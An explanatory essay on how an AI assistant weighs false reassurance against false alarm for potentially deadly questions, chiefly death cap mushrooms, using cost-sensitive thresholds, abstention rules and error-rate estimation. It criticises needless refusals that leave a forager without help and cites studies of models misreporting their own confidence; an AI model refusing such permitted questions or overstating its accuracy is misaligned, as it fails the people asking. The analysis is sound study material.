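# How an AI assistant should weigh false reassurance against false alarm when a wrong answer could kill

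## Two ways to be wrong about danger

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether a wild mushroom is edible, whether two medicines can be taken together, or whether a wire is safe to touch. An assistant can err by calling a dangerous thing safe or by calling a safe thing dangerous, and the two mistakes rarely do equal harm. How to weigh them is partly a question of decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, but it also depends on how often assistants err, what people do with the answers, and what happens to those people afterwards.

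Suppose someone photographs a pale mushroom under an oak tree and asks an AI assistant, "Can I eat this?" The mushroom is a death cap (*Amanita phalloides*), which resembles an edible button mushroom when young, as the toxicologist James Chenoweth explains in UC Davis Health's *What you need to know about wild mushroom poisoning*. The assistant replies that it looks like a field mushroom and should be fine.

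### What follows a wrong "yes"

Death caps contain amatoxins, a family of liver poisons. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026) divides the illness they cause into four stages. The first has no symptoms and lasts eight to ten hours on average, occasionally as long as 36. The second brings watery diarrhoea, stomach pain and repeated vomiting for up to two days. In the third, the person seems to get better while the damage to the liver and kidneys continues. In the fourth, the organs fail, with bleeding, confusion and sometimes death.

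The main toxin, α-amanitin, withstands cooking. It irreversibly blocks RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into the messages cells use to build proteins. Liver cells that take up the toxin stop making the proteins they need and die. *Posaconazole mitigates α-amanitin-induced liver injury by inhibiting STT3B-mediated glycosylation and cellular uptake* gives the lethal dose as about 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or about seven milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult.

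*Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) gives a modern fatality rate of 10–20%, even with medical care. It covers 39 poisonings in northern California between November 2025 and March 2026, of which four ended in death and three in a liver transplant. By May the state had counted 50 people hospitalized, four transplants and four deaths, according to a health department release in The Santa Barbara Independent, *El Niño Rains Could Trigger Another Poisonous Wild Mushroom Surge* (2026). An older paper, *Mushroom Poisoning* (Keller, Klukowska-Rötzler and colleagues, 2018), cites higher fatality rates of up to 15–30%. All these figures describe people who came to medical attention. Mild cases often go unreported, so the risk for everyone who swallows a piece of death cap is probably somewhat lower, though still very high. One of the four Californians who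 died had eaten a single large mushroom.

The course of the illness also makes the mistake hard to notice. After a day without symptoms, many people do not connect their vomiting with the mushrooms, and the gut stage looks like an ordinary stomach infection. A 29-year-old man in the California outbreak went to an emergency department, where doctors diagnosed gastroenteritis and sent him home. He came back the next day and died four days later. Keller and colleagues describe a patient in Bern who had normal laboratory values for three days and seemed to be improving. On the fourth day the patient's kidneys failed, and the hospital stay lasted 33 days.

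By the time anyone notices that the answer was wrong, the best time for treatment has usually passed. Activated charcoal can bind toxin that is still in the gut, but it becomes less useful with every hour. Dimitrova and colleagues therefore advise doctors to treat anyone with a credible history of exposure, even before symptoms appear. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved no drug for this poisoning, and American hospitals do not routinely stock silibinin, the milk-thistle extract that doctors often use. A transplant is the last resort for a failing liver, and in a Turkish series of 26 transplants, 69.2% of the patients survived. Most poisoned people recover (32 of the 39 in California did without a transplant), but if the assistant corrects its answer on the second day, that is too late to remove the toxin from the liver.

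### What follows a wrong "no"

Now suppose the mushroom in the photograph was a field mushroom, and the assistant called it deadly. The person throws it away and eats something else. Usually nothing more happens, and nobody finds out that the answer was wrong.

A false alarm is not always so harmless. One of the Californian patients had eaten wild mushrooms because of food insecurity, and for someone in that position a lost meal matters. A false alarm is also more disruptive when the person has already eaten, because the sensible response is then a phone call or a trip to hospital. In the Bern records, 51 people came to the emergency department over 17 years after eating mushrooms, mostly edible species that had been stored or prepared badly. About 80% went home within a day and none died. Doctors gave silibinin to 16 of them, some as a precaution before laboratory results were ready, and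 urine tests confirmed amatoxin in three. That is a considerable burden on people who were mostly never in danger, though far less serious than liver failure.

### Names for the answers

False reassurance means telling someone that a dangerous thing is safe, and a false alarm means telling them that a safe thing is dangerous. An assistant can also abstain, which means giving no verdict because the evidence is too weak, or refuse, which means declining to help because of a rule or a feared harm. It can hedge by adding a warning or a statement of uncertainty to its answer, or refer the person to someone better placed to decide.

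| Term | Foraging | Drug combinations | Electrical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reassurance | "That's a field mushroom, enjoy it" (it is a death cap) | "Ibuprofen is fine with your warfarin" (the pair can cause serious bleeding) | "The wall switch is off, so the wires in the ceiling are dead" (they may be live) |
| False alarm | "That's poisonous" (it is a chanterelle) | "Never combine paracetamol and ibuprofen" (to a healthy adult taking normal doses) | "You could be electrocuted changing that bulb" (the lamp is unplugged) |
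| Abstention | "I can't see the base of the stem, so I can't tell" | "I can't say without the name of the blood pressure pill" | "A photograph can't show whether a wire is live" |
| Refusal | "I don't answer questions about eating wild plants" | "I can't discuss medicines" | "I can't help with household wiring" |
| Hedge | "Probably edible, but be careful" | "Usually fine, though people react differently" | "It should be dead with the breaker off, but test it" |
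| Referral | "Show the whole mushroom to a mycologist" | "Ask your pharmacist, who can see your full list" | "Have an electrician open that panel" |

Researchers often use "abstention" for everything in the middle of that table. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as a language model's refusal to provide an answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) follows the survey in listing three causes: an unclear question, a gap in the model's knowledge, and a conflict with safety or other human values. In the table's narrower sense, the first two are abstention and the third is refusal.

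The distinction matters to the person asking, who learns from "I can't tell from this photograph" that the mushroom may still be dangerous, but learns only about a rule from "I don't discuss foraging". Inside a model, however, the two responses may be linked. When Itai and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small model, so that it withheld answers more or less often for one of the three causes, its behaviour shifted for the others as well. If larger models work the same way, a developer who trains away needless refusals could also remove some honest admissions of ignorance.

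Hedged answers are harder to classify. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back on questions they cannot answer, counts expressions of high uncertainty as abstention. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) counts a hedged best guess, such as "most likely red", as an answer. The second rule is better for dangerous questions, because "most likely edible" gives a hungry person a verdict to act on. If the mushroom is a death cap, that reply is false reassurance despite the hedge.

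A wrong answer can even pass a safety test because it includes a hedge. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark standard from MLCommons, instructs annotators to judge medical advice by whether it contains a disclaimer, regardless of whether it appears to be true. It prohibits calling a dangerous object "categorically safe", but "those two drugs are fine together, though do check with a pharmacist" would pass, even if the combination were deadly.

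### An answer without the mushroom in hand

A field guide shows the death cap next to its look-alikes, and the reader has to compare them. A traditional search page offers ten links that may disagree. An assistant gives one fluent answer, and search engines increasingly do the same. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an AI-written overview for 96.4% of them (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). Of the overviews for questions they classed as high-risk, 17.6% cited no source, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

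Many people accept an AI's answer without checking it. In an experiment on finding facts in videos, *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), up to 51.3% of participants accepted a plausible but false AI answer without checking the footage, and their confidence hardly changed. Checking does not reliably catch errors either. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) who consulted other sources looked for agreement with the chatbot's initial answer, and accepted a single match as enough. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that coached people in checking what they read on a search page topped by a deliberately wrong AI overview. Among 261 participants, the coaching did not significantly increase the share of correct answers. None of the participants in these studies was about to eat anything, and people may well check more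 carefully when a wrong answer could harm them.

The wording of a question may also make false reassurance more likely. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compared nine search engines, language models and AI overviews, and all three kinds did better on questions whose true answer was "yes" than on those whose true answer was "no". When someone asks "can I eat this?", the deadly cases are those where the true answer is "no". The comparison used written factual questions and no photographs, so it is only weak evidence about mushrooms.

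An assistant also cannot pick the mushroom up. According to Brandecker and colleagues, establishing that someone ate an *Amanita* takes a history of the meal, identification by a mycologist, and field tests such as a spore print, the pattern that a cap leaves on paper overnight. Photographs have some value. In two of the Californian incidents, state officials and mycologists recognised the western destroying angel, a close relative of the death cap, from pictures that patients supplied. But those experts already knew that the people who had eaten it were ill, a clue that an assistant doesn't have when it looks at a picture of an uneaten mushroom.

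### Before the meal and after it

Someone who sends a photograph and asks "Can I eat this?" may be deciding whether to eat it, as the wording suggests, but could equally be a walker with no intention of eating anything or a parent whose child has just swallowed a piece. The right answer differs in each case, even when the photograph is identical.

If the assistant can't tell whether a mushroom is safe, the person can avoid the danger by not eating it. Once they have eaten it, the same doubt calls for haste. When nobody can identify the species with certainty, Dimitrova and colleagues want supportive treatment to begin without delay, while others work on the identification. "I can't tell" is therefore a complete answer before the meal, but afterwards it is dangerously incomplete without the number of a poison centre. UC Davis Health likewise advises anyone who has eaten a doubtful mushroom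 to call the poison centre right away or go to an emergency department.

The harm from false reassurance also changes after the meal. Instead of leading someone to eat poison, it keeps a poisoned person at home during the hours when charcoal and early drugs do most good. Reported symptoms can mislead an assistant just as they mislead doctors. Vomiting that starts more than six hours after the meal is a classic warning sign, but earlier vomiting doesn't mean the species is harmless. One of the three patients in Bern with confirmed amatoxin poisoning fell ill within six hours. And "I was sick yesterday but I feel fine now" fits the third stage of amatoxin poisoning as well as it fits a passing stomach upset.

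An assistant can often find out how urgent a mushroom question is by asking "Have you eaten any of it?" HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, has a category for this skill called context seeking. Agnoli and colleagues put that category in their low-risk group, reasoning that a poor answer there is usually generic or incomplete and seldom an immediate danger. That seems wrong for a mushroom question, because whether the person should do nothing or hurry to a hospital depends on the missing fact.

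### When the asker is the likely victim

Much of the thinking about what assistants should refuse starts from requests by people who might hurt someone else. Refusing to give instructions for a nerve agent, for example, protects other people. The forager doesn't intend to hurt anyone. If the assistant refuses to answer, the forager still has the mushroom, still doesn't know whether it is safe, and may guess or try another app. Safety tests do not always cover this case. MLCommons had its suppliers write the AILuminate prompts in the voice of "malicious or vulnerable users", which does not describe an ordinary cook asking about mushrooms.

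The cook may not be the only one at risk, since people share meals. The Californian patients included an 18-month-old girl and a family of four who had gathered mushrooms in a regional park. Still, the person asking, like the people the answer should protect, nearly always wants to avoid being poisoned. An assistant needs a better reason to withhold information from such a person than from a would-be poisoner.

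### What the decision needs

Before an assistant chooses whether to give a verdict, abstain or refer the user to someone else, it needs to estimate how likely the thing is to be dangerous. That estimate depends on the photograph and on the base rate, meaning how common the dangerous case is among the cases people ask about. In Switzerland, foragers can have their harvests inspected at checkpoints. Keller and colleagues report that of 4,504 harvests inspected in the French-speaking part of the country in 2014, 12.5% contained poisonous species and 1.7% contained lethal ones. Those figures cover only harvests that people chose to bring in, and the rate varies by place and season. California usually records fewer than five amatoxin poisonings a year, a tenth of the number it recorded in the winter and spring of 2025–26.

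Whether to say "safe" also depends on how many times worse one false reassurance is than one false alarm. This ratio sets the highest probability of danger at which "safe" is still the better answer, and the assistant compares its own estimate of the probability with that limit.

This comparison assumes that people will follow the advice. Some will read "probably edible" as permission to eat the mushroom, and others as a reason to throw it away. Long experience may also lead someone to dismiss a warning. One of the men who died in California, aged 49, had eaten mushrooms similar to those he knew from Mexico.

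## When the odds justify saying it is safe

Even when an assistant is almost certain that a mushroom is edible, it can be better to call it dangerous. How certain the assistant must be before calling it safe depends on how much worse a false reassurance is than a false alarm. This threshold follows from a table of the four possible outcomes, in which the mushroom is either edible or poisonous and the assistant calls it either safe or dangerous.

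| | The mushroom is deadly | The mushroom is edible |
|---|---|---|
| Say "safe" | C(false reassurance) | 0 |
| Say "dangerous" | 0 | C(false alarm) |

### The reassurance threshold

Let p be the probability that the mushroom is deadly. Saying "safe" is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost, meaning the average over many such cases, is p × C(false reassurance). Saying "dangerous" is wrong with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). "Safe" is therefore the better answer when

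p × C(false reassurance) < (1 − p) × C(false alarm).

Collecting the terms in p on the left and dividing gives

p < C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(false reassurance)).

The right-hand side is the reassurance threshold. If one false reassurance is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. At 10,000 to 1, it is about 0.01%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, it would be 50%, and the assistant could give whichever answer was more likely to be right.

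Suppose a mushroom has a 3% chance of being a death cap, and wrongly calling it safe is 100 times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, which wastes a meal. Measured in wasted meals, the expected loss is 3 for answering "safe" and 0.97 for answering "dangerous", so the assistant should warn, even though 97 in 100 such warnings will be false alarms. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

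Elkan derives the threshold for any two-by-two table, including tables in which right answers also have downsides. One threshold is enough to decide every case, and it stays the same if every entry is multiplied by ten or increased by the same amount. An assistant therefore doesn't need to put a price on a human life if it has the ratio of harm between the two errors, although people will disagree about that ratio too.

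Each entry in the table measures only how much worse an answer is than the best one available, so a zero doesn't mean that nothing is lost. Someone who throws the mushroom away loses a meal whether or not it was deadly, but the table counts that loss only when the mushroom was safe. Elkan criticises a well-known dataset of German loan applicants for a similar inconsistency. Refusing a bad customer costs 0 and refusing a good one costs 1, but the two entries should be equal because refusal leaves the bank with the same money in both cases. The threshold is still right, because each column compares two answers about the same mushroom. But adding up the entries over a batch of answers gives the shortfall from perfect advice, not the total harm.

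Doctors used the same formula decades earlier to decide when to treat a patient with an uncertain diagnosis. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a National Academies chapter, credits it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. They set the treatment threshold at C/(C + B), where C is the cost of treating someone who is healthy and B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill. A warning about a mushroom is like a treatment in that most people don't need it but it is vital for a few.

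The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from someone's threshold for acting how they weigh the two errors. The chapter describes patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye needed for the definitive scan. Many physicians say they would start blood thinners if the chance of a clot were as low as 5 to 10%, which implies that they regard a missed clot as 9 to 19 times as bad as needless treatment. Similarly, an assistant that says "safe" when the chance of poisoning is 5% is acting as if a poisoning were at most 19 times as bad as a wasted meal, whatever its developer intended.

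The chapter's defence of relying on averages, even when one person's life is at stake, is that physicians can't be right every time but can choose the policy that produces the most good outcomes over a lifetime of decisions. That argument applies at least as well to an assistant, which may answer the same question for thousands of people.

### From a verdict to a probability

The threshold can't be applied without a value for p, and an identification app may give only a verdict. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 of the mushrooms people photograph is a death cap and the rest are edible. The app wrongly calls 17% of the death caps edible and correctly calls 80% of the edible mushrooms edible. In medical testing terms, its sensitivity is 83% and its specificity is 80%. Out of 10,000 photographs, the app would give the following verdicts.

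| App's verdict | Death caps | Edible mushrooms | Share that are deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Edible" | 17 | 7,920 | 0.21% |
| "Dangerous" | 83 | 1,980 | 4.0% |
| All photographs | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% |

This applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives a version that is easy to do by hand, in which the odds after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For an "edible" verdict, the likelihood ratio is the share of death caps that get the verdict divided by the share of edible mushrooms that get it, which is 0.17/0.80, or about 0.21. The odds of danger start at 1 to 99 and fall to about 1 to 466.

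An assistant that trusts these figures can pass on the "edible" verdict if a false reassurance is less than 466 times as bad as a false alarm. At 100 to 1, the remaining danger of 0.21% is well below the threshold. At 10,000 to 1, it is about 20 times too high, and repeating the verdict would do an expected harm equal to 21 lost meals, against roughly one for a warning.

The assistant should repeat the app's "dangerous" verdicts, even though they look poor by comparison, with about 24 false alarms for every death cap caught. A mushroom with that verdict has about a 4% chance of being a death cap, well above the 1% threshold that applies when false reassurance is counted as 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

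A change in the base rate can reverse the advice even if the app stays the same. If ten mushrooms in 100 were death caps, an "edible" verdict would leave a 2.3% danger, too high for reassurance at 100 to 1. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, which matters when an app was trained on equal numbers of deadly and edible mushrooms but is used where most are edible. If such an app reports a 10% danger, and only one in 100 of the mushrooms people send is a death cap, the true danger is about 0.11%.

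That correction assumes that the death caps and edible mushrooms in the new place look like their counterparts in the old one, which may not be true. An app could do worse in a week when most of the death caps are still young and button-shaped. Medical tests have the same problem. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* lists 13 studies of CT scans for detecting the spread of lung cancer, with sensitivities from 29% to 95%. If the imaginary app's sensitivity varied as widely, the danger after an "edible" verdict would be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.9%. Even a rough figure like this can sometimes settle the decision, because reassurance would be acceptable across the whole range at 100 to 1 and unacceptable across all of it at 10,000 to 1.

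A developer can also set the app to catch more death caps, but it will then flag more edible mushrooms too. In the example, one more percentage point of sensitivity catches one more death cap per 10,000 photographs, and one point of specificity corresponds to 99 edible mushrooms. At 100 to 1, these are worth almost the same, so the developer should keep raising sensitivity as long as each point gained lowers specificity by less than about one point. At 10,000 to 1, catching one more death cap would be worth flagging every edible mushroom in the batch. An app with only two answers would then be of little use, because it would label nearly everything dangerous.

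### Adding "I can't tell"

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 when a machine should decline to answer. His machine read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents, and could reject a smudged character so that a person could look at it. Chow assigned each outcome its own loss because, for example, reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The machine calculates the expected loss of each possible reading and of rejection, then picks the option with the lowest. Agrawala (1977) reprints Chow's paper and a 1970 sequel in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

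For the mushroom, the loss is still 100 for false reassurance and 1 for a false alarm. We can set the loss for abstention at 0.3, less than for a lost meal, because some people who hear "I can't tell" will take a better photograph or find an expert, and will eat the mushroom after all.

| Chance that it is deadly | Expected cost of "safe" | Expected cost of "dangerous" | Expected cost of abstaining | Best answer |
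|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.3 | "Safe" |
| 4% | 4 | 0.96 | 0.3 | Abstain |
| 80% | 80 | 0.2 | 0.3 | "Dangerous" |

"Safe" has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 100 × p is below 0.3, so the assistant should reassure only when the chance of danger is under 0.3%. "Dangerous" has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 1 − p is below 0.3, which means the chance of danger is above 70%. Between those limits, the assistant should say it can't tell. Allowing abstention makes the standard for reassurance about three times stricter and changes how the assistant should handle the app's "dangerous" verdicts. With a 4% chance of danger, "I can't tell" has a lower expected loss than a flat warning and is closer to the truth.

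The gap between 0.3% and 70% disappears if all errors are treated as equally bad. Chow made that simplifying assumption in 1970, which reduced the rule to a single confidence threshold. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.3 for abstaining, the machine answers whenever its best guess is more than 70% likely to be right. A machine following that rule would call a mushroom safe even if it had a 29% chance of being a death cap.

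Tests of language models often use the equal-cost rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores short factual answers against a stated threshold. At 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85 and an abstention scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 85% likely to be right. That is reasonable for trivia, where wrong answers are about equally bad. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, gives a version of the rule that also covers unequal costs. Under it, a model abstains whenever even the best available answer has an expected loss at least as high as the cost of abstaining. Someone still has to supply the costs, as *UtilityBench* (2026) points out in its discussion of using a model's confidence to make decisions.

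*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) builds the asymmetry into its reasoning. It assigns separate penalties to wrongly supporting a scientific claim, wrongly rejecting one and abstaining. It also breaks a claim into conditions and rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, however much support the others have. By the same rule, one clear sign of a death cap would outweigh any number of features that fit a field mushroom.

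The figure of 0.3 for abstention is right for a death cap only if nobody eats the mushroom after hearing "I can't tell". Suppose one in five people who hear that eat it anyway, while everyone obeys a clear warning. The loss from abstaining is then 20 when the mushroom is a death cap (a fifth of 100), and still 0.3 when it is edible. Chow's 1957 version allows for this by letting the loss from rejection depend on what the character really was. With the new losses, abstention is the best answer only when the probability of a death cap is between about 0.4% and 3.4%, and above that the assistant should warn. The choice between "I can't tell" and "don't eat it" therefore depends heavily on how many people would take "I can't tell" as permission.

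Each further abstention also prevents fewer errors as the standard rises. Chow showed in 1970 that the rejection threshold equals the rate at which further rejections prevent errors. When the machine already rejects every answer with more than a 30% chance of error, ten more rejections prevent about three errors. When it already rejects everything above 0.3%, preventing three more errors takes about 1,000 rejections, and the other 997 answers would have been right.

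### What a follow-up question is worth

The assistant can ask for more evidence instead of just saying "I can't tell". Death caps grow from a sac at the base of the stem, so a second photograph, showing the base, could help. Suppose, again for illustration, that such a photograph shows a sac in 95% of death caps and 2% of their look-alikes, and that the chance of a death cap before asking is 1%. Among 10,000 people in this position, 100 have a death cap.

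A sac would appear in 293 of the photographs. Of those, 95 would show death caps, so the chance of a death cap in that group rises to 32%. The other 9,707 photographs would show no sac, and five of them, or about 0.05%, would show death caps.

With losses of 100, 1 and 0.3, the assistant would have abstained for all 10,000 people, for a total loss of 3,000 meals. After the second photograph it can reassure 9,707 of them and abstain for the remaining 293. The total loss falls to about 590 meals, of which 500 comes from five people who are told that a death cap is safe. This saves 0.24 of a meal per person, so asking for the second photograph is worthwhile unless taking it is more trouble than that. Using a ratio of 100 to 1 means accepting those five false reassurances in return for more than 9,700 meals, and someone who finds them intolerable should use a higher ratio.

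At 10,000 to 1, the same question is not worth asking, because the assistant would abstain whatever the photograph showed. A 0.05% chance of danger is still too high for reassurance, and a 32% chance is too low for a flat warning. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives doctors the general rule that they should order a test only if the result could change what they do. Its example is a man with typical angina, the chest pain of heart disease, whose chance of coronary artery disease is already 90%. An abnormal exercise test would raise that to 98% and a normal one would lower it to 76%. Most physicians would begin treatment even at 76%, so the test would not change their decision.

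Pauker and Kassirer turned the principle into two limits on the probability of disease in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower limit, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. The limits depend on the test's reliability and risks as well as on the treatment. For the stem-base photograph at 100 to 1, the limits are about 0.02% and 16%, assuming that taking it has no downside and that the assistant must then say either "safe" or "dangerous". If the chance of danger is 30%, even a photograph showing no sac would leave the risk above the reassurance threshold.

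An "edible" verdict from the app brought the danger down to 0.21%. A second photograph showing a stem without a sac would bring it down to 0.011%, almost low enough for reassurance at 10,000 to 1, if the photograph works as well on the death caps the app missed as on death caps in general. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* calls this conditional independence and notes that people seldom check it in practice. The death caps an app misses may well be the young or half-buried ones, whose sacs are also the hardest to see. If the photograph revealed a sac in only half of them, the danger would be about 0.11%, ten times higher. A picture without a sac is also hardly evidence at all if the stem broke and the forager left its base in the ground.

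### Checking a very small probability

All of these calculations depend on the assistant's smallest probabilities being accurate. Putting the danger at 50% when it is really 52% doesn't change the advice. But if a false reassurance is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an assistant that puts a 2% danger at 0.1% will reassure people it should have warned. A model can make this mistake even if it is well calibrated on average, because the average is a poor measure of calibration in the rare cases at the bottom of the scale.

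Current models can't be relied on to follow a stated confidence threshold, even for ordinary questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open language models explicit scoring rules and recorded when they abstained. One fine-tuned model abstained on 10% of questions when the threshold was 0.5 but only 6% when it was 0.9, although a stricter threshold should have made it abstain more. With the threshold at 0.75, 46% of the answers it gave were correct. It overestimated its accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points, which is far too much error for a decision that depends on fractions of one per cent.

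A model with the wrong probabilities may still rank cases correctly, with riskier mushrooms above safer ones. Elkan observes this in naive Bayes classifiers, simple statistical models whose estimates tend to be close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding by experiment which of the model's scores corresponds to the desired threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It suggests a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on satellite and aerial images. An assistant could likewise have one tested cutoff for "safe" and another for "dangerous".

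Finding those cutoffs takes cases with known answers, which are expensive. Chow offered a way to avoid some of that expense. If a system's probabilities are right, its error rate can be calculated from how often it rejects cases at each threshold, without identifying any errors. For a dangerous question this is circular, because it assumes the probabilities are right when that is what's in doubt, so someone still has to count the errors.

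A good system makes so few errors that its error rate is hard to measure. Suppose an assistant says "safe" n times and is right every time. If its true error rate is r, the chance of this happening is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the error rate. This is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths, and advised using it when n is above 30. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, applies it to drug trials, where an adverse reaction not seen in 1,000 people may still occur in up to 0.3% of patients.

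A developer therefore needs about 300 trials without a mistake to show that fewer than one "safe" in 100 is wrong, and about 30,000 to show that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong. A single mistake raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 47,000 trials in all to show the one-in-10,000 rate.

Testing on death caps alone takes far fewer photographs. In the earlier example, with one death cap per 100 mushrooms and an app that passes 80% of the edible ones, the app must miss fewer than 0.8% of death caps to keep the danger after an "edible" verdict below one in 10,000. By the rule of three, about 380 death caps without a miss would be enough. Roughly the same number would turn up by chance in a test that produced 30,000 "edible" verdicts, so the saving comes from leaving out edible mushrooms, which add little information about misses.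 But the developer now has to know the base rate, and the 380 death caps have to resemble the ones people will photograph, in all their stages of growth and in bad light.

The 3/n figure is also a cautious limit, and it can mislead when someone uses it as the probability of danger. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that such conservative limits can backfire in later decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". After 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%, just above the reassurance threshold at 100 to 1. A Bayesian who began by treating every error rate as equally likely would expect a rate of 0.33%, well below the threshold.

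That estimate also depends on the prior, the starting estimate made before any trials. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice when nothing is known in advance, gives 0.17% from the same 300 trials. If abstention carries a penalty of 0.3, and the limit for reassurance is therefore 0.3%, the Jeffreys prior leads to "safe" while the earlier prior leads to "I can't tell". The paper's remedy is to include existing knowledge in the starting estimate. For mushrooms, experienced foragers have mistaken death caps for edible species, which is a reason to start well above either figure.

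*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits compounds the pessimism in each. Suppose the app and the stem-base check have each caught 300 death caps without a miss, which puts the limit on each one's miss rate at 1%. If the checks fail independently, multiplying the two limits gives a joint miss rate of one in 10,000, which is more pessimistic than a true 95% limit. But if they fail on the same young, half-buried mushrooms, the joint rate could be as high as 1%, and only testing both checks on the same death caps would reveal this.

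## How large the ratio should be, and when caution does harm

The ratios of 100 to 1 and 10,000 to 1 in the earlier examples were arbitrary. A developer can choose a real one by putting a monetary value on each error, as US government departments do when they weigh deaths against the cost of a safety rule.

### Putting a price on both errors

The departments use a figure called the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $141 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.1 million to prevent one death on average. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives $14.1 million as the US Department of Health and Human Services' central figure for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental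 Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value at $14.2 million.

Suppose that someone who eats a death cap has a 10% chance of dying, and that a lost meal is worth $20. A false reassurance then costs $1.41 million and a false alarm costs $20, a ratio of 70,500 to 1. The assistant should say "safe" only if the chance of a death cap is below 0.0014%, or about one in 70,000.

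| Assumption changed | Cost ratio | Reassurance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70,500 | 0.0014% |
| Life valued at $6.6 million | 33,000 | 0.0030% |
| Life valued at $21.5 million | 107,500 | 0.0009% |
| 20% chance of death | 141,000 | 0.0007% |
| Meal worth $200 | 7,050 | 0.014% |

The imaginary identification app fails the standard in every row, because a 0.21% danger remains after it gives an "edible" verdict. Adding the stem-base photograph lowers the danger to 0.011%, which is low enough only for someone who values the meal at $200. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 210,000 "safe" answers without a mistake to show that an assistant met the standard in the top row. The exact price put on a life therefore makes little practical difference for mushroom photographs.

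These figures include only deaths. Kearsley also values a year in full health at $726,000, at a 3% discount rate. If 8% of poisoned people needed a transplant, as in California, and each lost the equivalent of two healthy years, the cost of a false reassurance would rise by about 8%.

A stronger objection is that nobody would or could pay $1.41 million to escape a 10% chance of death. The value of a statistical life is a rate for small risks, and *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt, 2020) calculates how it falls for larger ones. In one example, a person with $60,000 and a 99% chance of surviving the year would pay $992 to reduce the risk of death by one in 10,000. The same person would pay $48,600 to remove the whole 1% risk, about half of what the small-risk rate implies. But someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom doesn't yet know that it is a death cap. At the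 threshold in the top row, the risk of dying from the meal is 1.4 in a million, well within the range where the rate applies.

A more troubling consequence of Hammitt's model is that the value of a statistical life rises with wealth. A hungry forager with no money would put a lower price on the risk and a higher one on the meal, so an assistant that used each person's own prices would reassure the poor more readily than the rich. Kearsley's figures use population averages, which put the same price on the risk for everyone. The meal is still worth more to the hungry forager, but the humane response is to help them find other food.

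Officials also disagree about how much different people's lives should count. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission drafted guidance that would have doubled the value for children. The economist W. Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for the agency's approach, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency, which had used about $11.7 million per life, has stopped counting lives saved and illnesses avoided when it evaluates air pollution rules, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). Leaving death by poisoning out of the assistant's calculation amounts to valuing it at zero, which raises the threshold to 100% and implies that the assistant should call every mushroom safe.

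### Limiting the deadly error instead

Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, object that it can be "difficult or immoral" to assign a weight to each kind of error. They mention the alternative of setting the ratio to the number of safe cases for each dangerous one. That makes little sense for poisoning. A false reassurance would count as 99 lost meals where one mushroom in 100 is a death cap, and as 9,999 where one in 10,000 is, although the harm to the person who eats it is the same.

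With the Neyman–Pearson approach, developers don't have to decide how many times worse a missed death cap is than a false alarm. The developer first sets the share of death caps the assistant may call safe, say 1%, then chooses the system with the fewest false alarms among those that stay within that limit. Huang (2026) explains in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* that medical researchers often set a minimum sensitivity and then maximise specificity because harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to quantify.

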